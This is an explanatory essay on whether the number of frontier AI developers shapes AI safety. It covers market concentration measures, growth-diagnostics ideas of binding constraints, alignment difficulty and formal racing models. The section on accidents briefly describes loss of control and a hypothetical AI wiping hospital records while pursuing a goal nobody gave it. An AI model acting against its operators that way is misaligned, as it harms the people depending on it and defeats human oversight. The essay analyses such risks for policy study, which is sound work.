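# Does the number of frontier AI developers decide how safe AI turns out to be?

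## Who builds frontier AI, and how concentration is measured

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. These systems write software, answer research-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, almost all in the United States or China. Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether the number of companies, say three rather than ten, affects how many disasters AI would cause or how severe they would be.

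People who think the number of developers matters a great deal usually argue that competition makes companies hurry and test less. They add that every additional developer is one more organisation that can make a catastrophic mistake, and one more source from which a terrorist or criminal might obtain a dangerous tool. Sceptics answer that two companies chasing an enormous prize may hurry as much as ten, that one law can bind ten companies as well as two, and that if nobody knows how to keep a very capable system under control, a lone developer will fail at it too. Others worry more about too few developers than too many. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that a monopolist could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's hold over it, but that a more scattered market would make it harder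 to control who gets powerful AI and to agree on safe practice.

### Developers, accidents, misuse and power

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI systems at or near the best capability of the day. Because the definition is relative, a company that stops improving can fall behind the frontier and still own a system that could help someone attack a power grid. CNAS uses a separate term, powerful AI, for systems whose capabilities matter for national security wherever the frontier is. Arguments about racing concern relative position, since companies race against whoever is near them, while arguments about misuse mostly concern what a system can do in absolute terms.

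A race is a contest in which each developer gains by finishing before its rivals and so has a reason to give up safety for speed. A company may not act on that reason, so it can be in a race and still test its systems thoroughly.

An accident is serious harm from an AI system that its developer did not intend. Accidents include loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Misuse is serious harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, similarly separates malfunctions, including loss of control, from malicious use. If a user talks a chatbot out of its safeguards and gets help with a poison, that is misuse, because the user wanted the harm even though the safeguards also failed. It is an accident if a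 system that runs a hospital's servers wipes the patient records while pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

"Safety outcome" is harder to define. Narrowly, it means how much serious harm accidents and misuse cause. A broader definition adds power concentration, in which a small group uses its command of AI to gain lasting control over others. Existing categories don't cover this well. A coup by a company's leaders using their own AI would count as misuse, but a gradual and entirely legal increase in dependence on one company probably would not, and it need not involve a malfunction either.

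The choice of reading can reverse the conclusion about concentration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging five developers into one cuts the chance of a catastrophic accident or misuse from 10 percent to 5, but raises the chance of a lasting seizure of power from 1 percent to 8. Suppose also that the two disasters exclude each other, so their chances add. The merger then halves the danger on the narrow reading, which counts only accidents and misuse, but raises it from 11 percent to 13 on the wide reading, which also counts seizures of power. Power concentration is serious enough to include, but it should be reported separately, because a single total would not show that the same merger can lower one danger and raise the other.

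### The developers at the end of 2026

Rankings of AI models change every few weeks and disagree with one another, so a list of frontier developers should rest on more than one ranking. The company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every major model and combines nine of those tests into an Intelligence Index. In November 2026 Anthropic led the index with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). All three companies are American. Three weeks earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index, the highest-scoring Chinese model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, at 46. DeepSeek and Z.ai, also Chinese, scored 32.

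A second measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. The table below shows each company's best score in Epoch AI's published list, which has results up to June 2026. The last column, derived from the scores and release dates in that list, gives the month in which any company's model first reached that level.

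| Developer | Country | A leading model in November 2026 | Best score with Epoch AI, June 2026 | Frontier first reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | 161.3 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 161.0 | April 2026 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | 155.1 | February 2026 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder | 154.6 | December 2025 |
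| Alibaba | China | Qwen4 Max | 153.2 | November 2025 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 152.7 | November 2025 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 151.4 | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 149.7 | August 2025 |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | United States | Grok 4.7 | 148.9 | August 2025 |

Other tests rank the leading companies differently. On Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google had the three highest places in the last full week of November, with Meta level on points for third. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, shows no OpenAI model in the overall top ten and the best Chinese model in 22nd place. In the same week, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), reported that OpenAI came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design,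 biology and quantitative trading. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) gives scores from a Chinese test called SuperCLUE, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 73.6, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 71.8 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 61.5. An American company leads on all of these tests, but which one depends on what the test measures.

### Counting developers

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of developers, which depends almost entirely on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries), gives a generous count of 47 language model developers in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Artificial Analysis names 16 companies in the chart that accompanies its page on Fable 5.2, including Mistral of France, one of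 the few from outside the United States and China. The OECD also counts companies that offer the best performance available at some price. It found 8, up from 2 three years earlier, though some may qualify because their models are cheap rather than because they are near the limit of what AI can do.

Fewer companies count as frontier developers under stricter criteria. Five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot) had the top model on at least one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's October index. Only three companies were within five points of the top score on the overall index in November.

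The industry has anywhere from 3 to 47 developers, depending on how they are counted. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is three or four companies at the frontier, depending on whether Meta is included, and about nine close enough to reach it in a good year. The smaller figure is probably the right one for someone worried about racing. For someone worried about who might release a dangerous system, even nine may be too few, because a developer well behind the frontier can still build a system that is dangerous in absolute terms.

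### The effective number of developers

A count treats a giant and a start-up alike. The effective number of developers corrects for size. Write each developer's share as a fraction, square the shares, add up the squares and divide one by the sum:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The effective number of developers is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. It is the number of equal-sized developers that would make an industry as concentrated as the actual one. Four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and one divided by 0.30 is about 3.3. If one developer has 90 percent and four others have 2.5 percent each, the squares add up to 0.81 + 0.0025 = 0.8125, and the effective number is about 1.2. The second industry has more developers but is much closer to a monopoly.

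Economists call the sum of squares the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If the shares are of users, and each user relies on one developer, the index is the chance that two users picked at random rely on the same developer. That chance is 30 percent in the four-company example and 81 percent in the lopsided one.

A merger between any two of the four companies reduces the count to three, but the change in the effective number depends on their shares. If the companies with 20 and 10 percent merge, the effective number falls from 3.3 to 2.9. If the companies with 40 and 30 percent merge instead, it falls to less than 1.9.

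The OECD calls data on market shares difficult to obtain, and it is not obvious which shares matter most for safety. Shares of the computing power used for training would show who is most likely to produce a new and dangerous capability, while shares of users would show how many people one faulty model could reach. A developer that trains enormous models and sells them to a handful of customers would have a large share of computing power but a small share of users. Any single effective number for frontier AI therefore deserves suspicion until its author explains which shares were used to calculate it.

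### The leader's lead, and how often it changes hands

The lead is how far the first developer is ahead of the second, in capability or in time. A gap in index points is hard to interpret, but comparing release dates converts it to months. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 on Epoch's index when it came out in May 2026, about six months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.4 in November 2025. Alibaba was therefore about six months behind the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, came within 0.3 points of a score that OpenAI had reached less than seven weeks earlier.

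For questions of safety, it is more useful to measure a lead in time, because testing takes time. A developer with a one-year lead could stop for three months to examine a worrying result and still be first when it resumed, but a developer with a seven-week lead would lose it unless its rivals stopped too.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI has found no later model that led for as long, and OpenAI's o1 came closest at a little over three months. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times up to June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

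That record counts models rather than companies, so the lead changes even when OpenAI replaces its own best model with a better one. By Epoch AI's scores and dates, seven models held first place in turn between August 2025 and April 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Only two of the six changes in the lead were between companies, from OpenAI to Google in November and back in December. Even a developer as strong as Anthropic went about two years without first place on this index. ProPakistani, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, which the company had last held with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

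Even that change was uncertain. The news report had Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch's own list has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and the range of uncertainty around each score is more than eleven points wide. The top scores stayed close over the following months. GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 stayed three points ahead on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By November, the newest models from the same two companies were the top two on Epoch's index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

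Anthropic led the other index in late October. Google then passed it, but Anthropic had retaken first place by 17 November, a change covered in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic led by three points only with Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting, which cost about $27 a task. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, points out that at the next setting down, Fable 5.2 ties with its nearest rival at 62.

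A small number of developers can be very closely matched. Three companies that keep overtaking one another would not necessarily feel less pressure than ten companies with one far ahead. The record doesn't show how companies behave under that pressure, because it contains nothing about testing or safeguards. It also covers only what companies choose to show. CNAS recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from public release in April 2026, after the model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. If a developer had a much better system that it used only internally, a public ranking would not reflect it.

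### Chips, access and decisions

Everything so far concerns the companies that train models. They occupy one layer of a longer chain. CNAS divides the industry into infrastructure (chips, data centres and cloud computing), foundation models, which are the large general-purpose models themselves, and applications, the products that other companies build on them. The OECD splits the first of these more finely and adds data, which gives five layers:

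- specialised chips and the equipment for making them
- cloud computing and data centres
- data for training
- foundation models
- applications for businesses and consumers

Concentration differs greatly from layer to layer. According to figures quoted by the OECD, Nvidia had 90 percent of the 2023 market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, and the three largest cloud providers together had 74 percent of theirs. By the formula, the effective number of chip suppliers is about 1.2, however the remaining tenth is divided. The effective number of cloud providers is at most about 5.5, which would require the three largest to be exactly equal and all the others to be tiny. These figures are three years old, and the shares may have changed. Some companies also operate in several layers. Google trains frontier models, designs its own chips and rents out computing power, and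 the OECD warns that such companies can favour their own products over those of rivals who depend on them.

Suppose ten equal developers all buy their chips from one supplier. The effective number of companies is ten in development and one in chip supply. The ten developers race each other, and each makes its own mistakes, but a hidden flaw in the chips would reach all of them at once. A government that wanted to slow all ten could start with the supplier. Calling this industry "concentrated" or "unconcentrated" without naming the layer leads people to misunderstand each other, because the risk of a race comes from development, while the means of restraining it lies in chip supply.

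The number of developers also doesn't determine how many people can use frontier AI. One developer could sell its best system to everybody, or ten could each restrict theirs to a few approved customers. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, to vetted security firms and other approved users. By contrast, anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model without permission, so a single developer can make one available to millions of people. The best open-weight models trail the frontier, which limits the danger for now. The risk of misuse may depend more on how many people can use a capability than on how many companies built it.

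At present each developer largely decides for itself how much testing is enough and when to release a model. CNAS describes safeguards against misuse as discretionary and left to individual firms. With nine developers, there are roughly nine separate judgments, and the least cautious developer may be the one that causes harm.

When one strong regulator oversees three developers, its minimum standard is a single decision that binds them all. Above that minimum, each company still chooses for itself, and they can still race over anything the rules leave open. If the regulator has approved a bad test, all three will pass it and all three will be unsafe. That would be a correlated failure, meaning failures at several developers that come from one shared cause. When the decision about the minimum is wrong, the industry has something closer to one chance of getting safety right than three, even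 though it has three developers.

The reverse case is a single project with rival teams inside it. Some people want governments to merge the frontier developers into one such project. By every measure above, the result would be total concentration, with a count of one, an effective number of one and no domestic rival to be ahead of. But if the director promises the next allocation of chips to whichever team finishes first, each team has the same reason to skimp on testing that a company has. If four teams each train their own system, there are also four attempts that can go wrong. The merger does add a director who can order all four to stop, can see all their results and need not fear that a fifth team elsewhere will carry on. This helps only if the director uses that position, and the advantage disappears if a foreign project is close behind.

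## What it means for concentration to be the binding constraint

Many things affect AI safety, and a government cannot act on all of them at once. It should put merging the frontier developers ahead of stricter testing rules or more safety research only if the number of developers is what holds safety back most. Economists would then call that number the binding constraint, meaning the limit that, if relaxed, would improve the outcome most for a given effort.

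### Shadow prices

The term "binding constraint" comes from constrained optimisation, the mathematics of getting the best result from limited means. Suppose a bakery has enough flour for 200 loaves a day, but its oven can bake only 150. The oven is the binding constraint, because more flour would add no bread, while another hour of oven time would add 15 loaves. A constraint's shadow price is how much the outcome improves when the constraint is relaxed by one unit, so it is zero for flour and 15 loaves for an hour of oven time. Both figures hold only for the bakery as it is now. If the oven could bake more than 200 loaves a day, the flour would run out first and more oven time would add no bread.

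In mathematics, a constraint binds if relaxing it slightly would improve the best achievable result, and several can bind at once. People who argue about policy usually use "the binding constraint" to mean the one most worth relaxing. That narrower use owes a lot to *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005), which aimed to help poor countries choose among economic reforms. Advisers often gave governments long lists of reforms, and *Growth Diagnostics* argued that a government with limited political capital should use it where it would do most for growth.

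They start from distortions, such as a tax or a missing market, that keep an economy from making the best use of its resources. Each distortion has its own shadow price, written λ (lambda). In simplified form, their central equation is:

gain from reducing distortion j = λⱼ + side effects on all the other distortions

The side effects can be good or bad, and each is weighted by the λ of the distortion it affects. Suppose a country puts tariffs on both cars and the steel used to make them. Cutting the steel tariff brings a direct gain. But the car tariff has already drawn too much money into carmaking, and cheaper steel draws in more. If the car tariff does enough damage, cutting the steel tariff leaves the country worse off.

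Economists can rarely work out all these side effects in advance. Hausmann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the largest λ, because side effects are less likely to cancel a large direct gain. This is sensible, but side effects can still cancel the gain. A merger of AI developers carries the same risk, because it might slow a race but also create a company that is too big to fail.

### How economists look for a binding constraint

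Shadow prices usually have to be inferred. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, offered a guide to doing so, and Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, lists the four signs they look for. A constraint probably binds if:

- its shadow price is high
- the outcome moves a good deal when the constraint tightens or loosens
- people go out of their way to get around it
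- those who depend least on the scarce thing do best

Hausmann illustrates the last sign with animals in the Sahara, in a passage Hahn quotes in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Camels, which need little water, thrive there and hippopotamuses don't, which suggests that lack of water limits animal life. Rodrik took this as a reason to doubt surveys that ask successful firms about their main problems, since the constraint may hurt surviving firms least. Hahn replies that a camel in a desert would still worry about water. He suggests separating the constraints that hold back existing firms from those that stop new ones forming.

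Brazil and El Salvador show why the signs matter. In the 1990s both countries saved little and had poorly schooled workforces, so a standard checklist would have included more saving and more education for both. Hausmann and colleagues looked at how much each country was willing to pay for them. In 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was over 30 percent after inflation, and the country had borrowed abroad almost to bankruptcy. Its economy grew when foreign money was easy to get and slowed when it wasn't. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks were lending spare money to firms in neighbouring countries. When emigrants sent more money home, Salvadorans saved less by almost the same amount, and investment hardly changed. Brazil was held back by a lack of saving, while El Salvador lacked investments worth making. Education followed the same pattern, with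 returns to schooling near the top of the Latin American range in Brazil and below average in El Salvador.

A wrong diagnosis can waste effort or even make the problem worse. Rodrik (2013) points out in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* that if a country is short of savings, reforms that make businesses keener to invest will push interest rates even higher.

The closest thing frontier AI has to an interest rate would be the profit a developer would give up for one more month of testing, but no market sets that price. There are also few cases to compare. Lippolis writes that Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner reason in terms of probability, asking how often countries with a given problem show a given symptom. Economists can estimate that from many countries, but the frontier AI industry has only one short history.

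### Causes, necessary conditions and sources of variation

Calling something a cause is a weaker claim than calling it the binding constraint. Education helps economies grow, and evidence from rich countries links it to spells of faster growth. Yet *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani) describes how average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010 while income gaps between countries widened. Schooling rose a great deal in Ghana, and by more than in Thailand, but Ghana's income per head stagnated while Thailand's boomed, so something other than years of school was holding Ghana back.

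Much of the new schooling taught very little, which complicates that evidence. In six of ten countries in one comparison, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. So governments had nominally relaxed the constraint without supplying many more skills, and we can't tell from the figures what better teaching would have achieved. A merger of AI developers would fail in the same way if rival teams inside it kept racing.

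A condition can be necessary without being the binding constraint. The Growth Lab, Hausmann's research group at Harvard, defines the binding constraint as whichever of the many things needed for growth is holding progress back most. A bakery needs flour, but more flour won't help if it already has enough. The two are easy to confuse. Production needs finance, and Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* that, after more than a decade of practice, it is still unusually hard to disprove that finance is the constraint. Arguments about AI can make the same mistake. Developers can't race without a rival, but removing one of ten rivals would not necessarily slow the other nine.

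The largest source of variation need not be the binding constraint either. Rainfall may explain most of the difference between good and bad harvests, but a farmer can't buy rain and may do better to spend money on fertiliser. Conversely, if an industry has always had three developers, their number explains none of the variation in its safety record, but changing that number might still have a large effect. Rodrik's maxim for economists who study growth spurts, "A constant cannot explain a change", rules out a constant as the explanation of past changes, but it doesn't show that altering the constant would have no effect.

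### One example, worked two ways

Suppose that AI safety depends on three inputs, each given an invented score from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge, or how well researchers understand how to make a system safe, scores 0.6. The time developers have to apply that knowledge before they release a system scores 0.3. Enforcement, or how reliably somebody makes them apply it, scores 0.5. The result depends on how the inputs combine, and the table compares two possibilities.

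| Change | Outcome if the weakest input decides | Outcome if the inputs multiply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Knowledge rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.105 |
| Time rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| Enforcement rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.108 |

If the outcome equals the weakest input, which here is time, then only more time improves it. A government that doubled its budget for safety research would not improve the outcome, because developers would have no time to use the results. Once time passes 0.5, enforcement is the weakest input and more time doesn't help.

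The binding constraint can change in real economies too. The Dominican Republic grew very fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, then suffered a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues suggest that weak institutions mattered more as the economy grew, until they became the binding constraint. A claim that concentration is the binding constraint on AI safety therefore needs a date, because it could be true in 2026 and false two years later.

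If the three inputs multiply, the outcome starts at 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09. Adding 0.1 to knowledge raises the outcome by 0.015, adding it to time by 0.03, and adding it to enforcement by 0.018. Since raising any input helps, the "binding" one can only be the one with the best return for the effort. Suppose adding 0.1 to time takes twice as much effort as adding 0.1 to knowledge or enforcement. The effort that raises the outcome by 0.018 through enforcement would then raise it by only 0.015 through time, so enforcement is the better place to start even though time is the scarcest input.

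Nobody has established which rule fits AI better. The weakest-input rule suits a process with a bottleneck, like the bakery, and multiplication suits a series of steps, each with its own chance of failing. The inputs might also partly replace one another, if researchers who understand a system very well need less time to check it.

The number of developers affects the outcome indirectly, through the three inputs, chiefly time and enforcement. Suppose a merger gives developers more time, raising that score from 0.3 to 0.4, but creates a company too important to punish, lowering enforcement from 0.5 to 0.35. Under the weakest-input rule, the merger helps, raising the outcome from 0.30 to 0.35. Under multiplication, it does slight harm, lowering the outcome from 0.09 to 0.084. Two people who agree on all the merger's effects could therefore disagree about whether to allow it because they use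 different rules to combine the inputs.

The merger might instead make enforcement easier, because inspectors would have fewer companies to visit. If enforcement rises to 0.6 along with the gain in time, the multiplied outcome is 0.144, a gain of 0.054. This is slightly more than the 0.048 from adding the gains of each improvement made alone, because each raises the outcome more when the other is present.

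The number of developers could also affect how much is known about AI safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. It points out that rival companies may scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. A merger would remove that incentive.

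Hausmann and colleagues first identify which input is scarce, such as a country's savings, and only then look for the distortion that makes it scarce. The same order helps with AI. If developers have too little time for testing, we still have to explain why. There may be too many rivals, but the reason could also be the size of the prize or the lack of a common rule.

The best remedy can also be something other than changing the binding constraint directly. Rodrik notes that a country with plenty of savings might still do well to save more, if doing so lowers the value of its currency and helps its exporters. Likewise, even if developers are short of time because the frontier is crowded, a common rule could be a better way to give them more time than a merger.

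### Four rival claims

People who disagree about concentration often argue past each other because they haven't said what they would compare it with. There are four claims to tell apart:

- **Too many developers is the binding problem.** Starting from today's industry, a given effort to reduce the number of frontier developers would improve safety more than the same effort spent on anything else.
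- **Too few developers is the binding problem.** The same effort would do the most good if it kept more developers at the frontier or brought new ones in.
- **Another variable is the binding problem.** The effort would do the most good if it left the number of developers alone and went into something else. The candidates are technical difficulty, time, common rules, security against theft, the size of the prize, and who leads.
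- **No single variable is the binding problem.** Several changes offer about the same return, or none of them achieves much without the others.

The first two claims contradict each other only if they are about the same harms, because there could be so many developers that accidents become too likely, yet too few to keep power dispersed.

Establishing that there are too many developers requires more than evidence that competition makes companies cut their testing. That evidence would show that the number of developers is a cause of danger, but not that a merger is the best use of a government's effort. The second claim would require comparing a merger, including its side effects, with rules, research and security.

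Two of the candidates listed under "another variable", technical difficulty and time, also need care. Technical difficulty is a property of the problem that no policy can change directly, so anyone who calls it the constraint presumably means that safety research has the highest return. "Time is the binding problem" and "too many developers is the binding problem" lead to the same policy unless there is a better way to gain time than merging companies.

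Forethought mostly supports the view that another variable matters more than the number of projects. It thinks the gap between good and bad versions of either one project or several is much larger than the gap between having one and having several, so it would put effort into governance that works in either case. It also leans against merging projects because that would concentrate power, although it describes its work as a rough research note and the overall effect as very unclear. Forethought compares one Western project with several, so its work offers little evidence on whether ten companies are more dangerous than three.

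Critics of growth diagnostics offer support for the claim that no single variable is binding. Rodriguez, whose objections Lippolis reviews, asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. That question has some force in the weakest-input example. If time and enforcement were both at 0.3, raising only one would achieve nothing, so a policy would have to raise both. Mercer-Blackman, writing about how development banks use the method, complains that it seldom produces priorities, because almost any problem can look like a major constraint in some context.

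Rodrik answers that a country with many problems still has to choose where to begin. Anyone who uses his method to recommend a policy must at least say which constraint it would relax and what evidence shows that the constraint binds. In *Diagnostics before Prescription* (2010), he concedes that evidence rarely settles such questions, but thinks it can often narrow a long list of possible constraints to a short one. For AI, a short list may be the most anyone can hope for at present.

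### Does the number matter only when alignment is moderately hard?

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. One argument against treating concentration as the binding constraint is that the number of developers matters only if alignment is moderately difficult. Extra care would make no difference if alignment were easy, because even ten hurried companies would all succeed, or if it were hopeless, because even a single careful company would fail.

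In a simple model, ten competing developers would each have three months for careful alignment work, while three would each have nine. The number of developers then decides whether alignment succeeds only if the work takes more than three months and no more than nine. Alignment would succeed in both industries if the work took two months, and fail in both if it took five years.

Within this model the argument is correct, but it doesn't show that the number of developers is unimportant. Nobody knows how much work alignment requires, so the benefit of having fewer developers equals the probability that the amount falls in the middle range. Someone who puts that probability at 20 percent should expect the smaller industry to raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is a very large benefit, but at 2 percent they should probably look for a better policy.

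The result also depends heavily on the sharp cut-offs. More time might instead raise the chance of success gradually. Let the chance be t / (t + d), where t is the time available in months and d is the difficulty, measured as the number of months that gives a developer an even chance.

| Difficulty (d) | Success with three months | Success with nine months | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
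| 6 months | 33% | 60% | 27 points |
| 60 months | 5% | 13% | 8 points |

The gain is still largest at middling difficulty, but it doesn't disappear at either end. In the hardest case, the extra six months more than double a small chance of success. In both models the number of developers matters most at middling difficulty, but whether it matters only there depends on the cut-offs.

The argument also risks being circular. If "moderately hard" just means "hard enough that the number of developers makes a difference", the argument is true by definition. To be informative, it needs a measure of difficulty defined without reference to the number of developers, such as how much work researchers need before a known type of failure stops recurring. Even then, more developers could make the problem less difficult if they publish their safety research, because each could use the others' findings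 and would have less work to do.

The easy case is less reassuring than the argument suggests, because it covers only one kind of danger. A perfectly aligned system does what its operator wants, even if the operator wants to make a weapon or take over a government. The number of developers could still affect who obtains such a system and whether anyone is strong enough to resist its owner. Easy precautions also work only if developers take them, and one developer in ten might not.

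This is partly why beliefs about alignment affect the case for a merger so much. Forethought's note puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. It accepts that if an AI takeover or the spread of world-ending technology were likely enough, those dangers could outweigh its worries about concentrated power. But if alignment were harder, that would strengthen the case for a single project only if the project gained time, and the note predicts that China would speed up in response.

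The number of developers might matter a great deal even if no amount of available time is enough to make a system safe. The safe course in that case is not to build it. A lone developer that recognised this could stop, but ten developers would all have to recognise it, and each would need some assurance that the other nine would stop too. The number would be irrelevant only if developers would carry on regardless, either because they couldn't tell that the problem was hopeless or because they expected somebody else to build the system anyway.

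## Why more rivals might mean less safety

The usual reason for wanting fewer frontier developers is that companies in a race cut corners. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- Being the first to build very capable AI is worth a great deal.
- Safety work slows a developer down.
- A developer bears only part of the harm that its carelessness could cause.
- Each additional rival gives a developer more reason to trade safety for speed.

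Two developers are enough for a race, so the case for having three rather than ten depends on whether additional rivals make the race more dangerous. Economists who have modelled the race disagree about whether they do.

### Objections to the premises

People who think the prize is enormous usually expect an early lead to become permanent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". So far, companies that lost the lead have kept competing and sometimes regained it. Aschenbrenner could reply that none of their models was AGI, so this record doesn't show whether a lead in AGI would be permanent.

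*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gets. They see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. According to the paper, however, racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so a country or company that speeds up may gain much less than it expects.

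Safety work can slow AI development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that building AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier". Three months of testing before a release, for example, delays that release. But some safety work also improves the product, because customers want a model that follows instructions. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. The premise that safety slows development is most convincing for work that customers never notice, such as testing for rare catastrophes or protecting a model from thieves.

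A developer also has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, since one that killed everybody would kill its staff and shareholders. But it counts only its own loss. In an invented example, a company is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion. Skipping a test adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe and earns the company $20 billion. This raises the world's expected loss by $1 trillion but the company's by only $10 billion, so the company skips the test.

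Liability law could make a developer give more weight to the damage it might cause, although nobody could sue after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability would still discourage developers from risking extinction. The same alignment failure could cause either a survivable disaster or extinction, and a developer can't reliably tell beforehand which it would be, so fear of being sued over the first would also make it more careful about the second. If this is right, a government could weaken the race without changing the number of developers.

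The effect of additional rivals is the hardest to predict. A new rival lowers everyone else's chance of winning without making the prize bigger, which might discourage them from taking risks. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that could destroy them all if it passed an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless.

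A developer's position in the race may also matter. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This suggests that if one of two developers is far behind, it could be more tempted to develop unsafely than it would be in a level race.

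### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

The best-known formal version of the racing argument is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2013 technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

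The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting corners helps a team more when the maximum capability, µ, is low. Abandoning all precautions raises a team's score by at most one point. If µ is 10, teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, so recklessness seldom decides the race, but if µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on how reckless each team is.

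Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. The result depends on what the teams know.

**No team knows any capability, even its own.** All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra chance of winning brings a gain of es. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop trimming when gain and cost are equal:

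es / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (en)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take every precaution if the formula gives a higher number. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If one team lowered its level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.005. A win is worth 0.4 on average at that safety level, so the team would gain 0.002. But the extra risk would reduce its expected payoff by the same amount, which is 0.01 times its 1/5 chance of winning.

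In the model, the number of teams affects only what a team risks by cutting a corner, not what it gains. A fifth team makes each team less likely to win, so each team's own precautions are less likely to matter to it.

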